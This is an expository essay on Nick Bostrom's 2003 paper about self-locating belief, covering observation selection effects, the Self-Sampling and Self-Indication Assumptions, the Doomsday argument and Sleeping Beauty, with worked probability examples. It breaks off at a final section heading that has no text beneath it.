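# Nick Bostrom's "The Mysteries of Self-Locating Belief and Anthropic Reasoning" (2003)

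## The essay and the bias it is about

"The Mysteries of Self-Locating Belief and Anthropic Reasoning" is an essay by the Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom, published in spring 2003 in volume 11 of the *Harvard Review of Philosophy*, pages 59 to 74. It is about a bias that arises because there can be no evidence without someone to have it, and about the rules of probability a reasoner might use to correct for that bias. In *Papers by Nick Bostrom*, his annotated list of publications on the subject, Bostrom says the essay summarises "some of the difficulties that a theory of observation selection effects faces" and offers a "sketch of a solution".

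The essay came late in a longer project. Bostrom wrote his first paper on these questions in 1996–97 and then a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000). The thesis grew into a book, *Anthropic Bias* (2002), which Routledge published in a series of outstanding dissertations edited by the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick. In *An annotated preprint archive*, an index of papers with his comments, Bostrom calls the thesis a precursor that the book has superseded. The book contains the full theory, and the sixteen-page essay, published a year later, is a short account of the problems and his proposed solution.

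The word "anthropic" in the title is misleading because the reasoning concerns observers of any kind, not just humans, as Bostrom explains in *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the online text of the book's first chapter. The cosmologist Brandon Carter coined the term "anthropic principle" in 1974 and has since regretted it. Later writers formulated more than thirty "anthropic principles", some with little connection to the original idea. Bostrom thinks the ones closest to Carter's are sound but too weak to be of any real scientific use.

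### Nets and planets

Suppose you catch a hundred fish in a pond, all longer than six inches, using a net whose mesh is too wide to hold small fish. The catch isn't evidence that the pond has no small fish, because you would have had the same sort of catch however many there were. Bostrom borrows this example of a selection effect from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. The same fault is familiar from opinion polls. In 1936 the *Literary Digest* took addresses mainly from telephone books and car registries and forecast that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won by a landslide, with strong support among poor voters, who often had neither a telephone nor a car.

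In an observation selection effect, the need for an observer filters the evidence. Anyone who asks how often intelligent life evolves on planets like Earth will live on a planet where it did, or at least trace their origin to one, however rare such planets are. So the fact that intelligent life evolved on Earth doesn't show that it evolves on most planets like Earth.

Bayes' rule makes this point precise. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. When evidence E comes in, the new credence in a hypothesis H should equal the old credence multiplied by how probable E was if H is true, and divided by how probable E was overall.

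P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the credence in H before seeing the evidence E (the prior), and P(H | E) is the credence after seeing it (the posterior). Evidence that is equally probable on every hypothesis under consideration leaves all the credences unchanged.

As an illustration, suppose a cosmos has a billion Earth-like planets. On one hypothesis, half of them produce intelligent life. On another, only one in a million does, which still makes about a thousand inhabited planets. On either hypothesis, every observer finds that intelligent life arose on their own planet, so P(E | H) is 1 and the finding favors neither. If the rate were instead one in a trillion, the chance of there being an observer anywhere would be only about one in a thousand, and our existence would count heavily against that hypothesis. Bostrom attaches the same condition to his own version, in which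 the evidence is neutral only between hypotheses on which intelligent life would have arisen somewhere.

More data of the same kind would not help us learn how easily life evolves. Bostrom imagines polling every intelligent species in the cosmos by telepathy. All of them would report that life had evolved on their planet, so we would learn nothing about this from their answers unless we also knew both how many had replied and how many planets there were.

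The philosophers Ian Hacking, Phil Dowe and Roger White dispute this. They hold that the fact to be explained is why life arose on *this* planet, with "this" working like a proper name. A hypothesis that makes life common does make life more likely to arise on any particular planet. Bostrom disagrees about what we learn from finding life on our planet. He takes "our planet" to mean whichever planet we turn out to be on, and that planet was bound to be inhabited.

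### The dungeon

A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* contrasts such beliefs with beliefs about how the world is in itself. Someone can know all the relevant facts about the world and still not know their own position in it, as in Bostrom's thought experiment Dungeon.

Bostrom imagines a world that consists of a dungeon with a hundred cells and one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. Every prisoner knows all this, but none can see the outside of their cell. Each prisoner therefore has a complete description of the world but doesn't know the colour of their own cell. Bostrom's answer, which he reports most people share, is that each prisoner should be 90% confident that their cell is blue.

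This answer relies on the Self-Sampling Assumption. As Bostrom (2001) formulates it in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, every observer should reason as though they were a random pick from all the observers in their reference class. The reference class is the group among whom one counts oneself for this purpose. For now it can include every observer, though Bostrom already suspected in 2001 that this was too broad. Under this rule, if a fraction x of the observers in a given world are in some position, then your credence that you are in that position, supposing that world is the real one, should be x.

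Bostrom defends the 90% answer in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, the fourth chapter of the book. If all the prisoners bet on blue, ninety of them win, whereas if they toss coins, about fifty do. He admits that this is not enough, because a rule that gave the right bet for every name, such as "if you are Harry Smith, bet on red; if you are Geraldine Truman, bet on blue", would make all hundred of them winners. But there are a great many such lists, most of them bad, and the prisoners cannot tell which is the right one, though they do know that ninety cells in a hundred are blue.

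The rule also can't be justified just by the fact that it makes ninety people win, since being certain of blue would produce the same ninety winners. The better argument is based on betting odds. Suppose each prisoner will buy, for 95 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the cell is blue. Together they pay $95 and collect $90. If they instead value the ticket at 85 cents, an outsider can buy one from each of them for $85 in all and collect the same $90. Ninety cents is the only price at which no one can guarantee that the group loses money. The argument is Bostrom's, but the prices are added here as an illustration. The argument assumes that all the prisoners should have the same credence, which seems fair when they all have the same evidence.

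In Dungeon, the right credence is 90% however the prisoners got there, as long as they cannot work out their own position from that history. A lottery may have assigned them to their cells, or they may have been there since the beginning of the universe, in places fixed by the laws of nature. The Self-Sampling Assumption is therefore a prescription about what to believe, not a claim that anybody was physically picked at random. Bostrom remarks that it needs no time-travelling stork that might have dropped you off at any point in history. People often object that no such lottery took place, which is true, but the rule does not depend on one.

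The Canadian philosopher John Leslie devised a case in which the observers live at different times. Three people receive an emerald in one century, and five thousand others do several centuries later. You have an emerald and do not know which century you are in. If everybody bets on the later century, five thousand win and three lose, so the sensible credence in the later century is 5,000 out of 5,003, or about 99.9%. So observers can apparently belong to the same reference class even if they never coexist.

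### From position to evidence about the world

So far the rule has only told people where they probably are. It becomes more powerful, and more controversial, when a fact about one's own position serves as evidence about what the world is like. A small case of Bostrom's from *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (2002) shows the step. God tosses a fair coin and creates three people in three rooms. If the coin lands heads, two of them have black beards and one has a white beard; if tails, two have white beards and one has a black. You look in the mirror and see a black beard. By the Self-Sampling Assumption the probability of that was 2/3 given heads and 1/3 given tails, and the prior for each was 1/2. Bayes' rule then gives

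P(heads | black) = (1/2 × 2/3) / (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3.

Even after you know the colour of your beard, you can still use the probability you would have given to a black beard beforehand, and the inference needs it. Bostrom insists on this in the 2001 paper. The rule of treating yourself as a random sample would be harmless and nearly useless if you had to drop it once you learned your position. The Doomsday argument, that our early place in human history means humanity will probably end relatively soon, depends on the same step.

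Bostrom's main reason for thinking science needs the step comes from cosmology. Many current theories say that the universe is infinite, or at least so large that extremely improbable things happen somewhere in it. Black holes, for instance, emit particles at random as they evaporate, and each has a tiny but nonzero chance of emitting a human brain in any given state, including that of seeming to read a particular number off an instrument. Given enough black holes, every possible human observation is made by someone. Bostrom calls such a universe a Big World.

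On one theory, the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin, which is what astronomers measure. On another, it is 3.1 kelvin. If both theories describe Big Worlds, then on both of them the probability that somebody observes 2.7 kelvin is practically 1. If the evidence is only that "someone makes this observation", Bayes' rule leaves the two theories as credible as they were before the measurement. Given a Big World, the same reasoning applies to any theory, not just those in cosmology. Bostrom takes this to be absurd, and few working scientists would disagree.

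Bostrom argues that we can't avoid the problem by counting only accurate observations and dismissing the deluded brains, because random processes also produce instruments and surroundings. Even a universe at 3.1 kelvin will contain unusual patches where the radiation really is at 2.7 kelvin and somebody correctly measures it.

Bostrom's own solution is to state the evidence more fully. We know that *we* observe 2.7 kelvin, not just that someone does. The Self-Sampling Assumption equates the probability that we would observe this with the expected fraction of observers who do. On the first theory, nearly everyone who measures the radiation competently gets 2.7. On the second, only freak observers and those in freakish places do, and Bostrom says there are "trillions upon trillions" of ordinary observers for each of them. Our measurement therefore strongly favours the first theory, as cosmologists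 already supposed.

This is a good argument that some rule for self-locating evidence is necessary, but a weaker one for the Self-Sampling Assumption in particular. Bostrom asks only for the assumption "or something like it", and adds in a footnote that he regards it as derived from a more powerful principle and valid only in special cases. The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, grants that freak observers "might appear to force acceptance" of the assumption, then tries to do without it. He proposes updating on everything one knows in full detail, memories included, except for facts about which observer one is. Bostrom's treatment also has a gap. Many of the cosmologies that raise the problem are infinite, and a fraction of an infinite population has no definite value without a specified way of counting. Bostrom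 assumes a finite though enormous number of observers to focus on the principle, which is reasonable for his purpose but leaves the infinite case open.

### The slow lane

The rule also applies to motorway traffic. Drivers often feel that the next lane is moving faster, and Redelmeier and Tibshirani had argued in *Nature* that this is an illusion with psychological causes. In *Cars in the next lane really do go faster* (2001), an article for a mathematics magazine, Bostrom replied that the feeling is often correct. Fast cars keep longer gaps between them than slow cars do, so a given stretch of road usually has more cars in its slower lane. A driver who thinks of the present moment as a random sample from all drivers' observations should therefore expect to be in the slower lane.

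As an illustration (the numbers are not from Bostrom's article), suppose 1,800 cars an hour pass along each of two lanes, one moving at 30 km/h and the other at 90 km/h. Dividing the flow by the speed gives 60 cars per kilometre in the slow lane and 20 in the fast one. At any moment, then, three in four drivers are in the slow lane and see the other lane going faster.

Someone counting passing cars from a bridge over the same road would get a different figure, an even split, because 1,800 cars an hour pass in each lane. Both counts are right. Over ten kilometres, a car takes twenty minutes in the slow lane and under seven in the fast lane, so half of the drivers are in the slow lane but three quarters of the driving time is spent there. In the 2001 paper on the Doomsday argument, Bostrom notes the general problem that the Self-Sampling Assumption leaves open how much weight each observer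 should have, and whether, say, long-lived observers should count for more. He sets the question aside there by imagining observers with identical lifespans.

*Against Self-Location* (2024) turns a related worry into an objection to the whole enterprise. It draws on Bertrand's paradox, a nineteenth-century puzzle in which the instruction to draw a chord of a circle "at random" has several natural readings, each with its own probabilities. The paper concludes that neither indifference between one's possible positions nor the other popular rules for self-locating credences are requirements of rationality that one could know *a priori*, and that some reasoning about multiverses may fail as a result. The ambiguity does little harm in the motorway case, because one can specify the question and then count cars. Nobody can count the observers in a cosmos, so the choice of weights there has to rest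 on argument alone.

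## The Doomsday argument and the Self-Indication Assumption

The Doomsday argument applies the Self-Sampling Assumption to the whole of human history. If you think of yourself as a random pick from all the humans who will ever live, it would be surprising to find yourself this early in history if many more were still to come, and much less surprising if few were. On this argument, you should therefore raise your credence that humanity will end relatively soon. Carter had the idea but never published on it. According to Bostrom and Ćirković's *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* (2003), Leslie published it in 1989 and developed it in a book, *The End of the World* (1996).

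The astrophysicist Richard Gott published his own version in *Nature* in 1993, reasoning about time instead of people. He argued that whatever we observe, there is a 95% chance that we are not seeing it in the first or last 2.5% of its existence. Humans have been around for about 200,000 years, so he gave a 95% probability that we will last at least 5,100 but no more than 7.8 million more years. Bostrom discusses the Carter–Leslie version, which, unlike Gott's calculation, takes into account what we know about particular dangers.

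### From 5% to 98%

A person's birth rank is their position in the sequence of all humans who will ever live. Yours is roughly 60 billion, because about that many people came before you. In the 2001 paper, Bostrom compares the hypothesis that there will have been 200 billion humans in total with the hypothesis that there will have been 200 trillion. Suppose you have considered asteroids, nuclear war and the other known threats and are still fairly optimistic, so you give the smaller total a credence of 5% and the larger one 95%.

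By the Self-Sampling Assumption, the probability of having any particular birth rank is 1/N if there are N humans in total. Your actual rank is therefore a thousand times more probable on the smaller total than on the larger. Bayes' rule gives

P(200 billion | rank) = (0.05 × 1/200 billion) / (0.05 × 1/200 billion + 0.95 × 1/200 trillion)

= 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.00095) ≈ 0.98.

Your credence in the smaller total has gone from 5% to 98%, and you have learned nothing new about asteroids or nuclear war.

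The result depends heavily on the inputs. Someone who began with one chance in a million for the smaller total would end up at about one in a thousand. If the two candidates were 200 billion and 400 billion, the same 5% would rise only to about 9.5%. (These two examples are not Bostrom's.) Bostrom thinks that, if the argument is sound, people have underestimated the risk of an early end, whatever their estimate was. It doesn't follow that the risk is high or that the end is only a few years away, since the timing depends on future population. At a steady 140 million births a year, the 140 billion people still to come on the smaller total would take a thousand years to be born.

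Considering only two possible totals is a simplification. Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver objected that one can make the expected total arbitrarily high by considering more possible totals. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, the seventh chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom replies that this objection would work against any forecast of extinction. By the same reasoning, anyone frightened by the Cuban missile crisis could have reassured themselves just by considering larger totals. In Korb and Oliver's example, the total may be any whole number of billions up to 2,048, and all values are equally probable beforehand. Learning that you are the 60 billionth person still cuts the expected total by more than 43%, to 562 billion.

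Another common objection is that a Cro-Magnon who used the argument would have been badly wrong. Bostrom grants this. But if everyone who ever lives guesses that they are not in the first tenth of humanity, nine in ten will be right, and a method that misleads people in unusual positions may still be a good one.

### Incubator and the urn

Bostrom's thought experiment Incubator has the same structure on a smaller scale. A dungeon has a hundred numbered cells and a machine that flips a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the machine creates one person in each of the first ten cells; if it lands heads, one in each of the hundred. Everyone knows the set-up but learns their own cell number only in the afternoon. Bostrom uses these numbers in *Beyond the Doomsday Argument*, in a reply to a critic, George Sowers.

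You wake in the morning. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, your credence in heads is 1/2, because the coin is fair and there would be people wondering about it either way. In the afternoon you learn that you are in cell 7. The probability of that was 1/10 given tails and 1/100 given heads, so your credence in heads falls to 1/11. Tails corresponds to a short human history, and cell 7 to a low birth rank. (Bostrom came to regard 1/11 as only one of the permissible answers, for reasons that turn on dividing a life into observer-moments.)

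Sowers had argued in the journal *Mind* in 2002 that birth ranks are not a random sample. They come in a fixed order, so only one rank can be "drawn" at any given date, whereas proper sampling requires every result to be equally probable whenever one draws. He imagined your boss asking you to find out whether an urn holds ten balls or a million. You start counting and have reached seven when the boss returns a minute later, so you can report only that the urn holds at least seven. Sowers thought our birth rank likewise shows only that at least 60 billion people will have lived.

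Bostrom first answers that the Self-Sampling Assumption never depended on a real draw. He adds that the urn case would produce a Doomsday-like shift if the boss were equally likely to return at any point in the count, however many balls there were. This second point is not very persuasive, because if the boss was going to return after a minute regardless, Sowers is right that a count of seven supports neither answer, and Bostrom needs some other reason to think our situation is different.

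Bostrom offers a thought experiment. Suppose you have partial amnesia and don't know your birth rank, and that humanity will total either 100 billion or 100 trillion people. If you learned that your rank was above 100 billion, you would know that the larger total was correct. Learning that it is below 100 billion must therefore make the smaller total more likely, because if learning your rank could only move you in one direction, you should have taken that into account already. Sowers can avoid this shift only if the amnesiac is certain, supposing the larger total is correct, of being among the first 100 billion people, even though 99.9% of the people in that history are not. Once you learn your rank in the thought experiment, you have the same evidence that you actually have now.

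Bostrom attributes the error to confusing "my rank is n" with "at least n people will have lived". The first implies the second, but the second doesn't imply the first. For example, at least one person has lived, but you are not the first person. He also changes Incubator so that the machine creates one person per day, and each dies before the next appears. A person's cell number then depends on the date, just as birth rank does. This doesn't help someone who knows neither the date nor their cell number, so it is hard to see why their morning credences should differ from those of people who all live at once.

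Adams (2007), in *Sorting out the anti-doomsday arguments*, also rejects Sowers's claim and shows that Sowers's thought experiment is equivalent to an earlier one by the philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks. This doesn't settle the Doomsday argument, since philosophers still disagree about Dieks's refutation. Dieks's objection is more serious than Sowers's. He accepts the shift but disputes the credences from which it begins.

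### Weighting by the number of observers

According to the Self-Indication Assumption, your own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. In the form that matters here, the support is proportional to their number:

P(N observers | I exist) ∝ N × P(N observers).

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, before you consider your birth rank, the smaller total in Bostrom's example gets a weight of 5% × 200 billion, or 10 billion, and the larger gets 95% × 200 trillion, or 190 trillion. Your credence in the smaller total drops to about 0.005%. Your birth rank then favours the smaller total by a factor of a thousand, which changes the odds from 1:19,000 to 1:19 and brings you back to 5% and 95%. This happens with any pair of totals above your own rank, because the factor N from your existence cancels the factor 1/N from your position.

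In Incubator, the same rule gives a credence of 10/11 in heads in the morning, since heads produces ten times as many people. After you learn that you are in cell 7, this credence falls to 1/2. Under both rules, learning the cell number shifts the odds toward tails by a factor of ten, but the rules give different credences beforehand.

Dieks made this move in 1992. Tomas Kopf, Pavel Krtous and Don Page showed in 1994 that the cancellation is exact, and Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock seem to have discovered it independently a few years later. Bostrom named the assumption. In his *Preprint archive* he calls Dieks "a closet supporter of SIA", though he admits that Dieks would vigorously deny it. According to Bostrom and Ćirković, the physicist Ken Olum was the first to take on the main objections. Olum argues in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2002) that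 we should treat people who might have existed the same way as people who do.

In some cases, nobody disputes the cancellation. Bostrom himself describes a universe known to contain a million civilisations of 200 billion people each and a million of 200 trillion, where you don't know which kind humanity is. Most people live in the large civilisations, which is a reason to think ours is large, but you are also among the first 200 billion of your species, which suggests it is small. These reasons cancel, so you should go by what you know about asteroids and wars. Olum gives a similar example about radioactive decay. If you find a nucleus in the laboratory and learn its age, Gott's reasoning would lead you to expect a short lifetime. But long-lived nuclei are around for longer, so you are more likely to find them, and you can conclude from the nucleus's age only that it has lasted this long.

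The large and small groups in one example, and the long-lived and short-lived nuclei in the other, all exist. The dispute is about whether one may reason in the same way when only one of the possibilities is real. Olum imagines a large pool of volunteers and an experimenter who will put either ten or a thousand of them into numbered rooms, depending on a coin toss. If she chooses them at random, being chosen is strong evidence that she needed a thousand, and then finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms brings the probability of each outcome back to 1/2. If she has guaranteed you a place, being chosen is no evidence about the coin toss, and a room number of ten or lower makes you 99% confident that there are only ten people.

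Olum thinks our existence resembles the random selection. In the guaranteed version, only ten people are certain to take part, so at most ten can have a guarantee. If a thousand take part, most of them began with different information from yours. To apply that version to the real world, you would have to think that you were bound to exist while most other people were not. He also finds an odd jump in the rival view. Suppose a coin toss produces ten billion people on one side and a smaller number on the other. Without the Self-Indication Assumption, your credence in the second outcome stays at 1/2 as the smaller number falls from a billion to one, then drops to zero when that number reaches zero. With the assumption, the credence falls smoothly.

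Bostrom replies that a volunteer who isn't chosen can know it, but nobody can find out that they don't exist. He thinks you are a sample from the people who actually exist, and that your existence counts only against hypotheses on which there would probably have been no observers like you. This explains why he accepts the jump, but it doesn't remove the asymmetry Olum objects to. Both have a coherent account of what it means to learn that one exists, and the examples so far don't show which is right.

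### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's main objection concerns cases where people don't know their birth rank, so nothing offsets the extra probability that the Self-Indication Assumption gives to worlds with more people. Suppose Incubator creates one person on tails and a million on heads. The assumption would make you 99.9999% confident of heads as soon as you woke up. You would still be about 99.9% confident if the machine used a wheel of fortune that gave heads only one chance in a thousand.

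The Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment applies the Self-Indication Assumption to physics. In the year 2100, physicists have narrowed the candidates for a theory of everything to two. The first implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion (10²⁴) observers, and the second implies a trillion trillion trillion (10³⁶). Theoretical considerations favour neither, so the physicists plan a simple experiment to find out which is true. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely. Bostrom finds this absurd and concludes that we should reject the assumption. Under the assumption, if one theory implied infinitely many observers and the other finitely many, we would have to be certain of the first, provided that both had some initial probability.

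The Doomsday argument can't be used to correct the philosopher, because he doesn't know his rank among all the observers in the cosmos. Monton (2002) argues in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank* that the argument works even for someone with no idea of their rank. Bostrom answers that everybody comes from some planet or region, so merely coming from this one can't be a reason to prefer the theory with fewer observers.

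Olum accepts the philosopher's conclusion if the two theories were equally probable at the start, but suggests that they may not have been. If a stranger offers you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today, you decline, and you also decline if he offers ten million. If you go by expected winnings, your trust in him must shrink at least as fast as the promised reward grows. Similarly, perhaps we should distrust theories in proportion to the size of the universe they describe, which would cancel the trillion-to-one advantage the philosopher gives to the larger universe.

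Bostrom and Ćirković find the analogy weak. Scientists prefer theories with few independent assumptions, but they don't similarly prefer theories with little matter, and cosmologists readily propose enormous universes. Bostrom and Ćirković also devise a second story, in which two theories agree on the size of the universe but differ by a factor of a trillion in how densely observers populate it. Because the sizes are equal, a penalty for size doesn't help. The philosopher bets ten thousand dollars against a thousand on the populous theory and loses. Although the experiment has only one chance in a million of misleading, he still thinks the other theory has only about one chance in a million of being true, and he accepts the same bet again. Olum could penalise theories for the number of observers instead of for size, but that would undo the Self-Indication Assumption and bring the Doomsday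 argument back.

The objection to Olum's penalty seems right. The story of the lost bet is less conclusive than it looks, because it stipulates a result that the philosopher considers almost impossible. A defender of his reasoning can reply that if the theories are equally likely, nearly everyone who might face this bet is in the populous world and wins it. The philosopher looks foolish only because we know which world he is in.

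Leslie had raised an objection that is harder to answer. Suppose a theory predicts that planets form only in a special zone of the galaxy, and astronomers then discover that the Sun lies in that zone. The discovery seems to support the theory. But under the Self-Indication Assumption, the rival theory that planets form everywhere was much more probable beforehand because it implies more observers, so the discovery only makes the two theories equally probable. Olum agrees that this is "quite counterintuitive" but accepts it. Ćirković, in his earlier paper *Is Many Likelier than Few* (2001), complained that the assumption muddles the testing of any theory that involves large numbers of observers.

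### Carlsmith's defence

Carlsmith's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority* (2022), makes the most direct case for accepting the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. Carlsmith begins with an example that he considers among the worst for his own side. God tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads and a million if it lands tails. You wake up alone in a white room. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, the probability of heads is about one in a million. Carlsmith calls this conclusion "a bullet we should consider biting", mainly because he thinks the alternative is worse.

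Carlsmith shows that people should sometimes change the odds they give a fair coin after it has been tossed, even when the number of people is fixed, much as in Bostrom's case of the beards. If God creates ten people either way, and gives a red jacket to one of them on heads and to all ten on tails, then anyone with a red jacket should put the probability of heads at 1/11 under both the Self-Sampling Assumption and the Self-Indication Assumption. The two assumptions give different answers only when the number of people also depends on the coin.

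The Self-Sampling Assumption can lead to equally presumptuous conclusions. Suppose both theories in Bostrom's story place the Earth at the exact centre of the universe, with the same numbers of observers as before. On either theory, only the people on Earth occupy that position, so the Self-Indication Assumption favours neither. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, with every observer in the reference class, finding ourselves at the centre is a trillion times more probable on the theory with fewer observers. A philosopher could again tell the physicists to cancel their experiment, this time favouring the theory with fewer observers. This is the reasoning of the Doomsday argument applied to the population of the universe. It much weakens Bostrom's objection as a reason to prefer one rule to the other, though not as a reason to be unhappy with both.

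Carlsmith also objects to reference classes, and an example from Olum illustrates the problem. God creates either ten humans or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees, depending on a coin toss. You are a human in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should be 99% confident that there are no chimpanzees if chimpanzees belong in your reference class, and 50% confident if they don't, even though you already know that you aren't a chimpanzee. The Self-Indication Assumption gives 50% in either case because, in Carlsmith's formulation, it counts only the observers who share all your evidence.

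Carlsmith acknowledges that infinite universes cause problems for the Self-Indication Assumption, and perhaps slightly less severe ones for its rival. He also tells a story in which God reaches into a hat of possible people and happens to pull you out, but admits that its metaphysics is suspicious. He bases his case on how the two rules perform across many examples, and allows that there may be a better theory nobody has found yet. Bostrom thought he had found one in 2002, which kept the idea of a random sample but let the reference class change with a person's information. Carlsmith argues that this theory doesn't work.

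## Sleeping Beauty, observer-moments and Bostrom's way out

Bostrom's theory starts from the point that you can be unsure what time it is as well as who you are. The best-known puzzle about this is Sleeping Beauty, which the philosopher Adam Elga brought to wide attention in 2000. On Sunday, experimenters tell Beauty the whole plan and put her to sleep. They wake her on Monday morning without telling her the day, tell her in the afternoon that it is Monday, and put her back to sleep in the evening. Then they toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they don't wake her again until the experiment is over. If it lands tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her on Tuesday, which feels to her exactly like Monday morning. When Beauty wakes up and doesn't know the day, what should her credence in heads be?

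### One third or one half

Elga's answer is 1/3. Beauty could be in any of three situations: Monday with heads, Monday with tails, or Tuesday with tails. If she learned that the coin lands tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so the two tails situations are equally likely. If she learned that it was Monday, she would be thinking about a fair coin that nobody had tossed yet, so the two Monday situations are equally likely. Each of the three therefore has probability 1/3. Frequencies also support this answer, since a thousand runs of the experiment would produce about 500 awakenings with heads and 1,000 with tails.

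David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up at least once, so waking up gives her no evidence about the coin. Her credence in heads stays at 1/2, and the two tails situations get 1/4 each. When she learns that it is Monday, she can rule out Tuesday, and Bayes' rule gives

P(heads | Monday) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

Beauty should therefore be two-thirds confident that a fair coin tossed that evening will land heads. Lewis accepted this. He thought known chances should normally fix our credences, but that Beauty has unusual evidence about the future, namely that she isn't in it yet.

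This is the dispute about the Self-Indication Assumption with awakenings in place of people. Tails produces twice as many awakenings, so someone who favours possibilities with more awakenings starts with a credence of 1/3 in heads. Learning that it is Monday then doubles the odds of heads and brings the credence back to 1/2. Lewis doesn't favour possibilities in this way, so he starts at 1/2 and the same doubling takes him to 2/3. Neal also draws this parallel and considers the arguments for 1/3 conclusive.

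Bostrom rejected both answers in *Sleeping Beauty and Self-Location* (2007). In his variant, tails leads to a million extra awakenings. Elga's reasoning then makes Beauty almost certain of tails when she wakes, much like the presumptuous philosopher. Once she learns that it is Monday, Lewis's reasoning makes her almost certain that the coin will land heads, as in the Doomsday argument. Bostrom's hybrid answer is that her credence in heads should be 1/2 both before and after she learns the day.

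The obvious objection is that this breaks Bayesian updating. Before Beauty learns the day, she has the same credences as on Lewis's view, so her credence in heads given that it is Monday is 2/3. When she learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads should become 2/3, but Bostrom has it stay at 1/2.

A bookmaker could profit from this, though the example is not Bostrom's. On waking, Beauty would pay 66 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, with a full refund if the day is Tuesday. On Monday afternoon, she would sell the ticket back for 51 cents. If the bookmaker makes the same offer at every awakening, she loses 15 cents per run, however the coin lands. The bookmaker never needs to know more than she does.

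### Observer-moments

Bostrom's reply depends on dividing people into observer-moments, short time-segments of an observer's life. On Monday morning, Beauty can suppose that "this moment", in which she doesn't know the day, falls on Monday. By the afternoon, "this moment" refers to a different moment. She has learned the day, but she has also lost the information that she is currently ignorant of the day, because that is no longer true. Her afternoon evidence is therefore not her morning evidence plus one new fact, and Bostrom concludes that Bayes' rule doesn't force her to adopt the credence she had worked out in advance.

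This reply is incomplete, because a similar change happens whenever anyone learns anything. After you read a thermometer, you are no longer someone who is about to read it, but you should still use the probabilities you had beforehand. Bostrom needs a reason why the change matters in Beauty's case, and he finds it in the reference class.

In *Observation Selection Theory*, the tenth chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom replaces the Self-Sampling Assumption with a Strong Self-Sampling Assumption, which says that you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. In his first example, Mr. Amnesiac is the only observer who ever exists. He spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2, and he can't remember how long he has been anywhere. At any point he should be two-thirds confident that he is in Room 1. It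 doesn't matter whether a moment lasts five seconds or an hour, as long as all the moments have the same length.

The stronger rule partly settles how much weight each observer should have, a question Bostrom had left open in 2001. Longer-lived observers have more observer-moments and so count for more. He suggests measuring length by the amount of thought and experience instead of by the clock, so that a mind running on a faster computer would have more moments per second. He does not decide whether clearer or more intense moments should have extra weight.

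### Incubator again

Incubator has ten people if the coin lands tails and a hundred if it lands heads. Suppose each person has one observer-moment in the morning, before they know their cell number, and one in the afternoon, when they know it. Bostrom does the calculation for a smaller version with one or two bearded occupants, but the same method works here.

If every observer-moment belongs to the same reference class, the result is the same as under the original rule. There are 20 moments on tails and 200 on heads, and in each case exactly one includes the knowledge of being in cell 7. The probability of being that moment is 1/20 on tails and 1/200 on heads, so credence in heads falls to 1/11.

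Now suppose the class can depend on what a person knows. In the morning, everyone has the same evidence and belongs to one class. Everyone in that class has this evidence whichever way the coin lands, so credence in heads is 1/2, with no extra weight for the outcome with more people. In the afternoon, people in cells 11 to 100 can work out that the coin landed heads, while people in the first ten cells are still in doubt. If those still in doubt form their own class, it has ten members whether the coin lands heads or tails. One of them is in cell 7, so the probability of being that person is 1/10 either way, and credence in heads stays at 1/2.

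Separating the afternoon from the morning would not have been enough, because cell 7 is one of ten afternoon moments on tails and one of a hundred on heads, which gives 1/11 again. The people who already know the answer also have to be in a different class, and Bostrom justifies this on the grounds that they differ from the others in a way that matters to the question.

He generalises the method in what he calls the Observation Equation. In simplified notation, the credence in a hypothesis h given evidence e is

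P(h | e) = (1/γ) × Σ P(w) / n(w).

The sum runs over every possible observer-moment that fits both h and e. For each one, P(w) is the prior probability of the world w in which it exists, n(w) is the number of that world's observer-moments in the reference class, and γ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bostrom (2005) points out that not dividing by n(w) would amount to accepting the Self-Indication Assumption. In this calculation, he treats observer-moments outside the class like rocks and doesn't count them.

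The equation can give either answer to Sleeping Beauty. If her reference class contains only her own awakenings in which she doesn't know the day, heads gets (1/2)/1 and tails gets two terms of (1/2)/2, so her credence in heads is 1/2. If the class also includes very many observer-moments of other people, n(w) is almost the same on heads and tails. Tails still has two terms and heads has one, so her credence in heads is close to 1/3. Bostrom thinks this explains why people who imagine a long series of experiments favor Elga's answer of 1/3, while people who imagine a single experiment favor Lewis's answer of 1/2.

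In the reworked Incubator, however, learning your cell number can leave your credence in heads at 1/2 or raise it to 1, but can never lower it. Averaging over all the cells you might be in, you should expect in the morning to be about 73% confident of heads by the afternoon, even though your present credence is 50%. Bostrom had argued against Sowers that if a discovery can move your credence in only one direction, you should already have taken it into account. If a change of observer-moment excuses Bostrom from that requirement, it also weakens his case against Sowers.

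### The verdict on the Doomsday argument

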